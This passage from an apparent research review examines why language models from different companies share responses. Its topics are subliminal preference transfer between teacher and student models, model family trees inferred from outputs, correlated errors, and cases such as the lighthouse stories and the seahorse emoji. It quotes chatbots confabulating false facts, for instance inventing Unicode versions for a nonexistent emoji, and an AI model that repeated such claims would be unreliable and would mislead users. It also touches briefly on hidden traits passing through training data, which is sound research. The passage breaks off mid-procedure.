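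| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial parameters but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Companies that collect only a rival's replies do not have those probabilities, so the results with numbers are closer to their situation.

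Subliminal learning could in principle give two chatbots a shared inclination that no search of the training text would explain. But in experiments on it, models passed on simple preferences, not definitions or details such as 212 shoppers in Leeds, and most of the models were small. All of the experiments required one model to train on another's output.

### Family trees drawn from outputs

When developers do not say how their models are related, researchers can try to infer it from what the models write. Yax and colleagues adapted a method from population genetics. They took 128 fragments of text about mathematics, had each model continue every fragment 32 times, and compared the first four characters of the continuations. If P₁(t | c) is how often one model continues fragment c with characters t, and P₂(t | c) is the same for another model, their similarity is

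S = Σ P₁(t | c) P₂(t | c) / √(Σ P₁(t | c)² × Σ P₂(t | c)²)

where each sum covers all fragments and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues applied this to 111 open and 45 closed models. For five descendants of Mistral 7B, the tree's branches matched the published history, though a version based on code put the root in the wrong place. The method mostly grouped models by family, but it mixed OPT, Pythia and Falcon with some GPT-3 models. The researchers attribute this to Common Crawl and suggest that those GPT-3 models may have trained on it too. Results for chatbots are less reliable because chat services add hidden text to each prompt.

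Shared training data can make models as similar as shared ancestry does. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the 20 most likely next tokens that models gave for each of 250 prompts, using a layer near the output. It scored the similarity of two models' lists as the number of tokens on both divided by the number on at least one.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
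| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Each of the top two figures is based on only three pairs, but a further comparison supports the first. Models from other projects that were trained on the same text collection as Pythia also resembled Pythia, including one with a quite different architecture. The similarity between two Pythia models appeared within the first 1 per cent of training, when they could answer hardly any of the factual prompts, so shared knowledge of the right answers does not explain it.

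The scores for different relationships overlap, so one score cannot settle how two models are related. Among 33 candidates, the test ranked the true base of an R1 distillation first in one case out of five and second in the rest. *Stemma* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of wording by sorting replies into a fixed set of decisions and checking whether a suspected descendant makes the same ones. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most ancestry tests still rely on thresholds without statistical guarantees. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that similar outputs are not always a reliable sign that two models are related.

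Models that are far apart on a family tree may still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models and found no association between PhyloLM distance and how often models gave the same wrong answer. A different distance, based on replies to ordinary chat prompts, did predict shared wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. However, PhyloLM could be run only on chat versions of the models, where it works least well.

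### How often models make the same mistake

Correct answers reveal little about independence, because any two good models will agree that Paris is the capital of France. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average across pairs was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models chose at random among the wrong answers. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten choices, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

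The accuracy of two models affected their agreement more than whether they came from the same company. In the first dataset, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13.5 points. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no disclosed direct link between them.

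Unrelated models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A common misconception can lead unrelated models to the same wrong answer, just as it can with unrelated people. Errors in the answer key may also contribute, because two accurate models that both give the right answer will then appear to share a mistake.

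Still, the overlap in errors can be extreme. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of some 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 picked the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six more, 36 of them did. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right.

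Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with k options, expected agreement is

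a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers accidental agreement on a wrong one. For example, if both averages are 0.8 and there are four options, expected agreement is 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a κ of 0.28. Zero means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

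Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Average κ rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this rise, because κ was only slightly higher on harder questions. This study and Kim's main datasets used multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how often models would invent the same explanation of a term in their own words.

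### When two models accept the same false claim

False recognition of the same term by two chatbots is one kind of shared error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact rate. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

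One study tested 15 open models from five families with classifiers that read a true-or-false judgement from each model's activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

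The formula shows why switching to a model from another family may help so little. Suppose two chatbots each explain 33.4 per cent of invented terms, the average from PhantomBench. At a correlation of 0.36, both will explain the same invented term 19 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 17 per cent. Asking whether the term exists had an average false-alarm rate of 16.2 per cent, so with that question both chatbots would be wrong about 7.5 per cent of the terms, even at a correlation of 0.36. Changing the question therefore helps more here than choosing a less similar second model, provided that it does not lower the hit rate too much.

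### What five yes answers are worth

Under the rates assumed earlier, a model has seen 10 per cent of the terms, and it says yes to 90 per cent of those and to 33.4 per cent of the rest. If one model says yes, there is a 23 per cent chance that it has seen the term. Now suppose that a tester asks five such models what a term means, and that the term was in the training data of either all five or none.

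If the models' errors are independent, all five will answer yes to 59 per cent of seen terms (0.9⁵) but only 0.4 per cent of unseen ones (0.334⁵). A term that gets five yeses then has a 94 per cent chance of having been seen. If the models always answer alike, the other four answers add no information, and the chance stays at 23 per cent, as it was after one yes.

Real models fall somewhere between. A common summary is the effective number of models:

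effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent models is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their answers. For five models with r = 0.6, it is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the share of models that answer yes. If each model answers yes with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent models, it would be p(1 − p) / m. The effective number is the value of m that makes the two variances equal.

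This assumes that every model is equally likely to say yes and that every pair is equally correlated. Here, the tester also has to calculate r separately for seen terms and foils. In a mixed list, accurate models would appear strongly correlated because they were all right.

The formula also describes only how much the share of yeses varies, not how often the models are unanimous. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more models fail together. The table shows how much this matters for the five models. In the two middle rows, r is 0.6 for both seen and unseen terms.

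| How the answers are related | All five say yes, seen terms | All five say yes, unseen terms | Chance the term was seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alike | 90% | 33.4% | 23% |
| Alike on 60% of terms, independent on the rest | 78% | 20% | 30% |
| Some terms more plausible than others to all five (beta distribution) | 82% | 16% | 36% |
| Independent | 59% | 0.4% | 94% |

Most measured correlations are somewhat lower than 0.6, though they come from other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared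 with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them, which averaged about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but 21 combinations of model and prompt were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models with a correlation of about 0.52 were equivalent to 1.6 independent votes.

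None of these studies measured r for invented terms. A tester can estimate it by giving every chatbot the same foils and checking how often the chatbots accept the same ones.

Adding more chatbots soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.6, a sixth model would raise it from 1.47 to 1.5, and fifty models would raise it only to 1.64. A single yes from a chatbot with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would give even odds, which are higher than the odds after five yeses at r = 0.6.

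## Cases observed in public models, traced and untraced

Users have noticed that public chatbots from different companies share several responses for no obvious reason. Researchers have tried to trace some of these responses to a source, with varying success.

### Elias in the lighthouse

A chatbot asked for a story on no particular subject may well write one about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. To find out how common such stories are, Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by sending five versions of the request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. They used another model to pick out the names, places and jobs in each story, and a statistical cut-off to separate the 11 most common words from the rest: three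 names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one place (lighthouse) and seven jobs (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor).

At least one of the 11 words appears in 88.3 per cent of the stories. A lighthouse appears in 51.2 per cent, although the request never mentions the sea, and 56 per cent of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". If two chatbots each had a 51.2 per cent chance of including a lighthouse, both would include one 26 per cent of the time.

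The 88.3 per cent is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno chose the most common words in these same stories. A comparison with human writing is a better check. On a Reddit forum where people write stories on request, only 0.09 per cent of 272,600 stories mention a lighthouse. The table shows how often five of the words appear per million words of text.

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | Novels, 2007–2021 |
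|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 53 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 22 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 108 | 0.0 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 10 | 7.2 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 10 | 5.5 |

Novels don't explain the pattern, so Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo 3. The words were about as rare in the pre-training text as in novels. They then used a classifier to find fiction in the post-training data, which identified 78,958 stories. Of these, 3,053, or just under 4 per cent, contain at least one of the 11 words.

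The fairest comparison is between OLMo's stories and the stories it trained on, because the other three models' training data are unpublished. OLMo's stories mention a lighthouse about 190 times as often as the stories in its post-training data do, and the name Elara about 60 times as often. Simply copying the frequencies in that data would not produce these differences.

The count of 78,958 training stories may include passages that aren't stories. On a test with equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction passages, the classifier identified nearly all the fiction but also labelled about a third of the non-fiction as fiction. Even if only a quarter of the 78,958 were real stories, and that quarter included all 3,053 that contain one of the words, the share with one of the words would be about 15 per cent.

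### What the search did not settle

WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with ChatGPT, and datasets derived from it supply about three quarters of the stories in OLMo's post-training data and more than half of those with one of the 11 words. But only about 3 per cent of WildChat's stories contain such a word, compared with 8.0 per cent in the data that train the model to prefer the better of two answers and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on its own replies. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that these small datasets may have had a disproportionate influence, and they think it likely that all current models used preference data of this kind. That would make the lighthouse a case of shared post-training data, but nobody outside the other three companies can check this.

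Counting words across all the stories may also miss the relevant frequency. Much of the fiction is about characters from Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, presumably because users asked for them by name. A model that receives only "Write a story" has to rely on examples where the user gave no details. Lighthouse stories are concentrated among generic fiction, so their share of the replies to such open requests, which the paper does not report, could be well above 4 per cent.

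Preference training can also turn a small share into a large one. In the standard theory, it changes the probability of a reply y from p₀(y) to

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", r(y) is the score that the training assigns to the reply, and β controls how closely the model has to stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 4 per cent of a model's stories feature a lighthouse before this stage and that these stories score 4β higher than the rest. Their share would then rise to 69 per cent. Why a lighthouse should score higher is another matter. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and so towards the few stories that are safe.

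They leave that idea to future work. The direct test would be to retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories and see whether the lighthouses disappear. A test that needs less computation would use the copies of OLMo that its developers released after each stage of training. If the copy trained only on sample answers rarely wrote about lighthouses and the next one often did, the preference stage would be the likely cause.

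### Each family's favourite names

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found that recurring names differ from company to company, which seems to be the opposite of a shared Elias. They gave nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini 30 prompts that asked for fictional experts instead of stories, such as "Invent a fictional neuroscientist for a short story". Aris Thorne appeared in 93 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, and Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT's most common name was Elara Voss, which appeared in at most 23 per cent of any version's replies.

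The two studies agree once the words in the lighthouse stories are split by model. Elias comes mostly from Gemini, Mara from GPT and Elara from OLMo, while Claude rarely uses any of the three. All four models write about the lighthouse, so Hamilton and Mimno's summary that models differ little is true of the theme but not of the names. A name can also be specific to a task or version. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered Aris Thorne when asked for an expert, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite offered Elias when asked for a story.

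Similarly, two chatbots might both say that the Tellmark effect concerns prices and brand names, but one might credit Elena Vasquez with discovering it and the other Aris Thorne. A user who asked only what the effect was would think that both models recognised the same thing. Asking who discovered it would show that each had filled in a name it tends to produce.

Brzozowski and Chung also report that the names come in pairs. When they asked for two experts, Elena Vasquez often appeared with Marcus Chen, and Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova, while Elara Voss had no regular partner. They describe the pairs as far more frequent than chance, but their figures for Claude support a weaker claim. In Sonnet 4's 30 replies, Vasquez appeared 18 times and Chen 9 times. If the two names were unrelated, about 5.4 replies would include both, and 7 did. Across all nine versions of Claude, the pair appeared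 26 times, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Some of that excess might come from the prompts, if certain kinds of request lead a model to use all of its most common names at once.

The names also change between versions. The name Elena Vasquez fell from about two thirds of replies in Sonnet 4, from May 2025, to 6 per cent in Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung call this active suppression, but they infer it from the decline alone, and a change of training data could also have caused it. The decline was uneven, with a rate of 6 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and 30 per cent in the later Opus 4.5. With 30 prompts, 6 per cent is only two replies.

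### Where the names may have come from

Brzozowski and Chung did not search any training data, but they discuss two attempts by bloggers to trace the names. Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in the descriptions of 26 science-fiction books in a public dataset. That might explain the surname, but not why Gemini puts "Aris" in front of it. Max Read suggested that Elara Voss is a blend of two video-game characters, Lilian Voss and Elara Dorne. Read says hardly anyone used the full name before language models did, and that it now appears in more than 62 books on Amazon. If he is right, the models combined familiar parts into a new name and repeated it until it seemed to be recalled from training data.

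A name that one model uses often may also have spread to another. The name Elara is absent from the novels that Hamilton and Mimno checked and very rare on the web, but it occurs 108 times per million words in OLMo's post-training stories. Many of those stories come from conversations with ChatGPT, so OLMo may have learned the name from ChatGPT's output, although OLMo's developers never set out to copy its choice of names.

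Papers credited to the invented experts have since appeared online. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, that were attributed to two nonexistent journals. Although they had searched by journal, not by author, the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. On ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, they found a paper credited to both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne. Models from any company could learn from such pages to treat both as real scientists.

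These records also make it harder to check whether a source is older than the chatbot. They give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps show that 99 per cent of them were registered in March and April 2026. If the owner of the note found a paper on the Tellmark effect by Elena Vasquez, dated 2021, the date alone would not show that the paper is older than the chatbot.

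### The seahorse emoji

Elias is a character in a story, but models have also presented something nonexistent as fact. In 2025, GPT-5, Claude and other models told users that there was a seahorse emoji, and when they tried to print it, they produced fish, horses and unicorns.

Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) explains that Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse. The Japanese phone emoji sets of 1997 and 1999 did not have one either, and Unicode's managers declined a proposal for one in 2018. Yet many people clearly remember a small seahorse emoji with a curled tail, usually facing left. A false memory that many people share is called a Mandela effect, after the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

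Users were right that different models made the same mistake, but not every model of the time did. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT kept contradicting itself and Claude did little better, but Gemini and Meta AI correctly said that the emoji didn't exist. In a public test called seahorse-bench, a small Qwen model also said in one reply that there was no such emoji. One reply from a Mistral model began with "Yes!", offered a unicorn, and then said that Unicode had no seahorse.

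### Why the models printed a fish

Theia Vogel, a researcher who was working independently, examined the failure layer by layer. At the final layer, the model compares its activations, h, with a stored list of numbers for every token it can print. The score of token t is

score(t) = h · uₜ

where uₜ is the list for that token. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to print the token. Vogel used the logit lens, a method that applies this scoring to earlier layers as well. It shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there.

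According to the summary in *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), the model's late layers build something that works like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". For an animal that has an emoji, this combination would give the correct token the highest score. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that when there is no correct token, the scoring step still has to rank the tokens that exist, and the closest one is a fish.

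The fish then becomes part of the text that the model is continuing. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a suggestion by the writer van der Meulen that a correction is now the most likely continuation, because training text contains many statements followed by corrections. The model then tries again, and the same thing happens. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the long, self-contradicting replies that people posted.

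The mechanism explains the fish and probably the loop. It doesn't explain why a model answered yes when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists, since it can answer yes without trying to print one. The statement "there is a seahorse emoji" is false, and several newer models now reject it, although they still have no seahorse token to print. Both facts count against Spicker's argument that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its list of printable tokens falls short, so that no amount of factual training would help.

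### Where the yes came from

duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* quotes Vogel's two explanations for why models say the emoji exists. The models may have learned the false memory from the many people who wrote about it, or models and people may have made the same inference separately. Unicode has a tropical fish, an octopus, a shark and a shrimp, so a seahorse is a reasonable guess. These correspond to two of the rival explanations for the Tellmark effect: an error common among people and the plausibility of the parts.

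Testers could distinguish between the two explanations, inference and human false memory, by asking about other sea animals that have no emoji and whose emoji nobody claims to remember. If models said these emoji exist as often as they say the seahorse emoji does, inference would be enough to explain the error. If they said so only for the seahorse, human false memory would be the better explanation. Without this comparison, the cause remains uncertain, and both may well have contributed, since people who guessed that the emoji existed would have written about it and models would then have trained on their writing.

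Asked about the emoji's colour, Gemini 3.5 Flash later described an orange creature in profile, "usually facing left". The question did not mention a direction, and people who misremember the emoji also tend to say that it faces left, so the model may have picked up the detail from their descriptions. But most animal emoji face left, so the model could have guessed it just as easily.

### How newer models answer

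Opper, an AI company, hosts public sessions in which several models answer the same question. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all answered no, while GPT-5 still answered that the emoji had been in Unicode for years. The models could read one another's arguments, so their answers are not independent.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also took part and argued that the seahorse emoji exists before it dropped out. It claimed that Unicode had approved the emoji in version 15.0, in September 2022. In another session on Opper, it gave the version as 11.0, from 2018. In a third, also on Opper, it gave a code number for the emoji. Another model correctly objected that there is no seahorse emoji, but made up the claim that the number belonged to the flamingo, when it actually belongs to the seal. Kimi said the emoji exists in all three sessions, but its supporting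 details changed, as one would expect of confabulation.

Some newer models still answered as if the seahorse emoji existed when the question assumed it did. In Opper's *what color is the seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 replied that it does not exist, but Gemini 3.5 Flash called it orange and said it was approved in 2021, and Grok 4.3 called it blue. An earlier Grok and an earlier Gemini had both answered no when asked whether the emoji exists. Because the two questions went to different versions, and each version replied only once, the wording may not be the only reason the answers changed. PhantomBench tested thousands of invented terms and also found more errors when a question assumed the term existed than when it asked whether the term existed.

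A model that correctly says there is no seahorse emoji may have learned about the famous mistake, which is easier than knowing the full list of emoji. When heise asked about the emoji, Gemini mentioned the discussions on TikTok and Reddit and added that AI models hallucinate it. Claude Fable 5 called it a well-known example of the Mandela effect. Both answers suggest that the models had learned about the mistake. The seahorse is therefore no longer much use as a foil, for the same reason that "cholarine" stopped being one.

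A seahorse emoji turned up in July 2026. Matt Sephton's *Long time no sea* (2026) describes the manual of a Toshiba word processor from 1988, which had a built-in set of pictures that the manual calls emoji. One is a seahorse, which takes the dragon's place among the zodiac animals because the Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". Emojipedia is reluctant to treat this as the origin of the false memory, since very few of the people who remember the emoji can have used that machine. The models' claims about Unicode are still false, but anyone who had previously said that no device ever had a seahorse emoji would have been wrong, even though many people had looked for one.

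### A report of 95 per cent similarity

Some reports of shared responses include impressive statistics but no traced source. In *Cross-Model Semantic Convergence Across Independent LLM Architectures (Preliminary Data + Replication Request)*, the pseudonymous viniburilux describes giving one standard prompt, the Fractal Input Protocol, to 16 or 17 model instances representing about 8 to 10 architectures from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The replies reportedly showed "high semantic-structural convergence", with similarity above 95 per cent.

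The post lists three possible explanations: the prompt may strongly constrain the replies, the models may share an underlying structure, or the result may be an artefact of the prompt's design that better controls would remove. It does not claim that the models are aware or that they coordinate, and it asks for criticism, better controls and independent replications.

Every model received the same input in a separate session, so no model could copy another's reply during the test. The post also links to transcripts and analysis scripts, so others can check the calculations. These controls don't address the first and third explanations, because all the replies still answer the same prompt.

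A similarity of 95 per cent means little without a figure for ordinary questions on the same measure, and the post neither gives that figure nor describes the measure. Every chatbot would give nearly the same reply to a prompt asking for the months of the year, and replies to a prompt that prescribed a set of headings would share a structure whatever their content. Even the lists of adjectives that Berg and colleagues collected after a prompt about Roman history had an average similarity of 0.628.

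The other statistics don't fill the gap. The post reports a chi-squared value of 1,247.3, which measures how far a set of counts departs from expectation:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The post does not state what was counted or what the expected counts were. χ² also grows with the amount of data. Twice as many replies in the same proportions would double it, although the models would be no more alike. A large value can show that the replies were not random text, but nobody expects chatbots to answer a prompt with random text.

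The post also reports a Cohen's d of about 4.8. This is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by their typical spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a d of 4.8 means that they overlap by less than 2 per cent. The figure implies a comparison group, but the post doesn't identify it. If the comparison group was replies to unrelated questions, a d this large would be unsurprising, because any two explanations of income tax are more alike than an explanation of income tax and a soup recipe.

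The 17 model instances provide fewer than 17 independent results, because several came from the same companies. If their average correlation were 0.39, as Kohli measured on another task, they would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent models.

Particular words in the prompt could also have a strong effect. The titles of the linked preprints include the invented words "Gratilux" and "LuxVerso", and *lux* is Latin for light. If the protocol contains such words, models could easily converge on talk of light, just as they link "Tellmark" to marketing. Even without such a cue, the word "light" appears in 84 per cent of the stories in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment, where models were prompted only to tell a story.

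The preprints are on Zenodo and have permanent identifiers, as do Elena Vasquez's papers. These identifiers show that someone deposited a file, but not that anyone checked the result.

A replication would not cost much, since a few hundred replies would be enough for a first look and Hamilton and Mimno paid 180 dollars for their 20,000 stories. The replicator could give the same models the original protocol, a version with matched foils in place of its unusual words, and an ordinary prompt of similar length and layout. If all three produced a similarity of about 95 per cent, the format or the measure would explain the result. If only the ordinary prompt scored much lower, the cause would be something in the protocol's style rather than its particular words. The words themselves would need an explanation only if the original also scored clearly higher than the version with foils, and the first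 explanation to check would be their ordinary associations, such as light.

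## A procedure for testing a claim of unexplained recognition

A test supports a claim only if the claim could have failed it. Linguists who want to know whether a model has learned a grammatical construction, such as the odd word order in "a terrible five weeks", often check whether the model can pick out sentences that contain it. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) ran this kind of check on constructions that don't exist, to simulate what happens when a claim can't fail its test.

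One test used 500 English sentences, 100 for each of five ordinary patterns such as the passive, and five invented technical-sounding names, including "Pristine Exemplar" and "Reverted Focus". Each prompt gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six more sentences, and asked it to pick the three that were instances of the named construction. All the sentences in a prompt followed the same pattern, so the pattern gave no basis for choosing three. GPT-4 declined only a handful of times. Over 100 prompts for each name and pattern, its grouping of sentences was 90 to 95 per cent consistent, whichever name and example it received. A linguist who believed that Reverted Focus was a real construction would have mistaken this consistency for confirmation.

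In a second experiment, an algorithm split each set of 100 sentences into two groups according to the activations of a small open model, Pythia 1.4B. Dunn and Eida then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. It scored 0.93 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) on these meaningless splits, but only 0.79 to 0.93 on real differences between patterns.

Both results depend heavily on the method. The algorithm formed its groups from the same activations that the classifier was then given, so the classifier was almost certain to succeed. In the first experiment, most pairs of sentences that appeared together in a prompt did so only once, so they could not be sorted inconsistently. If those pairs count, random sorting would score about 94 per cent, and Dunn and Eida give no figure for random sorting. These problems weaken their evidence that models believe in false constructions, though they also support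 the paper's warning about tests that can only confirm a claim.

Asking four chatbots only about the Tellmark effect is a poor test of recognition, because any fluent answer looks like recognition. A better procedure has several steps. The claim could fail at any of them, and each step rules out a particular alternative explanation.

### Fix the claim and the scoring rule in advance

The tester should first write down the claim in a form that a result could contradict, such as "In reply to an open question, models from at least three families describe the Tellmark effect more alike than they describe comparable invented terms." The tester should also choose in advance which models to ask, how many replies to collect and which single measure will decide whether the claim passes. Using several measures makes a lucky pass more likely. With five independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance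 of succeeding by luck, at least one will do so about 23 per cent of the time.

The procedure also needs a rule for refusals, because responses that deny any knowledge of a term are very similar across chatbots. One option is to exclude refusals when comparing descriptions and to score an item zero if fewer than two model families describe it.

The replies that first impressed someone can't count as evidence, because nobody would have made the claim without them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of example can matter. It re-examined *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different models' writing is, whose best-known example was metaphors about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any data, and time turned out to be one of the topics with the least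 varied replies. The Tellmark effect may likewise be the one striking case among many terms that a user tried, so the plan should list the others.

### Make the foils and add rare real terms

A program can make the foils, as Jung and Gonen's did, by recombining parts of real terms and discarding any result that already occurs in a large text collection. For the Tellmark effect, the parts should come from surnames, brands and the names of real effects in consumer psychology. The foils should match the target in length, spelling and apparent age. Because "mark" suggests marketing, the tester needs a second set in which every name ends in "mark", such as the "Fennmark effect". The two sets test whether a plausible name, or plausible parts, are enough to explain the replies.

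To check that the foils are well matched, the tester shows a shuffled list of the 20 terms to a few people who know consumer psychology but haven't heard the claim, and asks which term is most likely to be real. If they choose the Tellmark effect much more often than one time in 20, the foils aren't plausible enough.

Ideally, someone would have picked the name "Tellmark" at random from the same list as the foils, as with a marker string. Nobody did, so the reliability of its rank depends on how well the foils match it.

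Even if the name had been chosen at random, a high rank would not identify the source. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* gives an example in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because many other pages mention Harry Potter. A high rank for the Tellmark effect could also come from any page that uses the name.

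The last items on the list are about 20 real terms that occur only a few times in an open text collection. If the models respond to these terms just as they do to the foils, the test is too weak to detect a rarely mentioned term, and a low rank for the Tellmark effect is not evidence either way about whether the term was in the training data.

### Use fresh conversations

Chatbot apps can give a model information that the user doesn't see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with a set of instructions, and the company does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on. A temporary chat can still use saved memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. If a chatbot can draw on last week's conversation about the Tellmark effect, that conversation is enough to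 explain why it recognizes the term.

Using an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, avoids most of this because requests contain no hidden app instructions by default. But the API and the app can behave differently. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ranges. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate and slightly more consistent. Adding versions of the hidden instructions that had circulated publicly did not reliably remove the difference.

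The main test should therefore use the API, with a smaller repeat in the app where the user first noticed the effect. For the repeat, the tester can copy Wang and colleagues' controls. They opened a new browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, turned off memory and tools, and sent each question to all the systems within seconds. They could not turn off web search in Gemini's app, so they told the model not to search. Apparent recognition there is weak evidence, because the model may have searched anyway.

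A new conversation for every question also keeps the foils from affecting the replies about the target.

### Ask an open question before giving any detail

The main question should supply only the name, as in "What, if anything, do you know about the term 'Tellmark effect'?" Any mention of prices or brand names then comes from the model. The tester should ask other questions in separate conversations. These can include whether the term exists, who first described it and when, and finally a leading question, such as "You know the Tellmark effect, the one about prices and brand names?"

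The tester asks the same questions about the foils, including the detail about prices. If the models describe the Tellmark effect correctly only when the question supplies the description, and accept the same description of the Corvane effect just as readily, suggestion is enough to explain the replies.

Each type of question needs several wordings. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), four prompts give a very uncertain estimate of how much the wording matters. The tester should report results for each wording separately, since an average over neutral and leading questions would hide the effect of suggestion.

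### Repeat the questions

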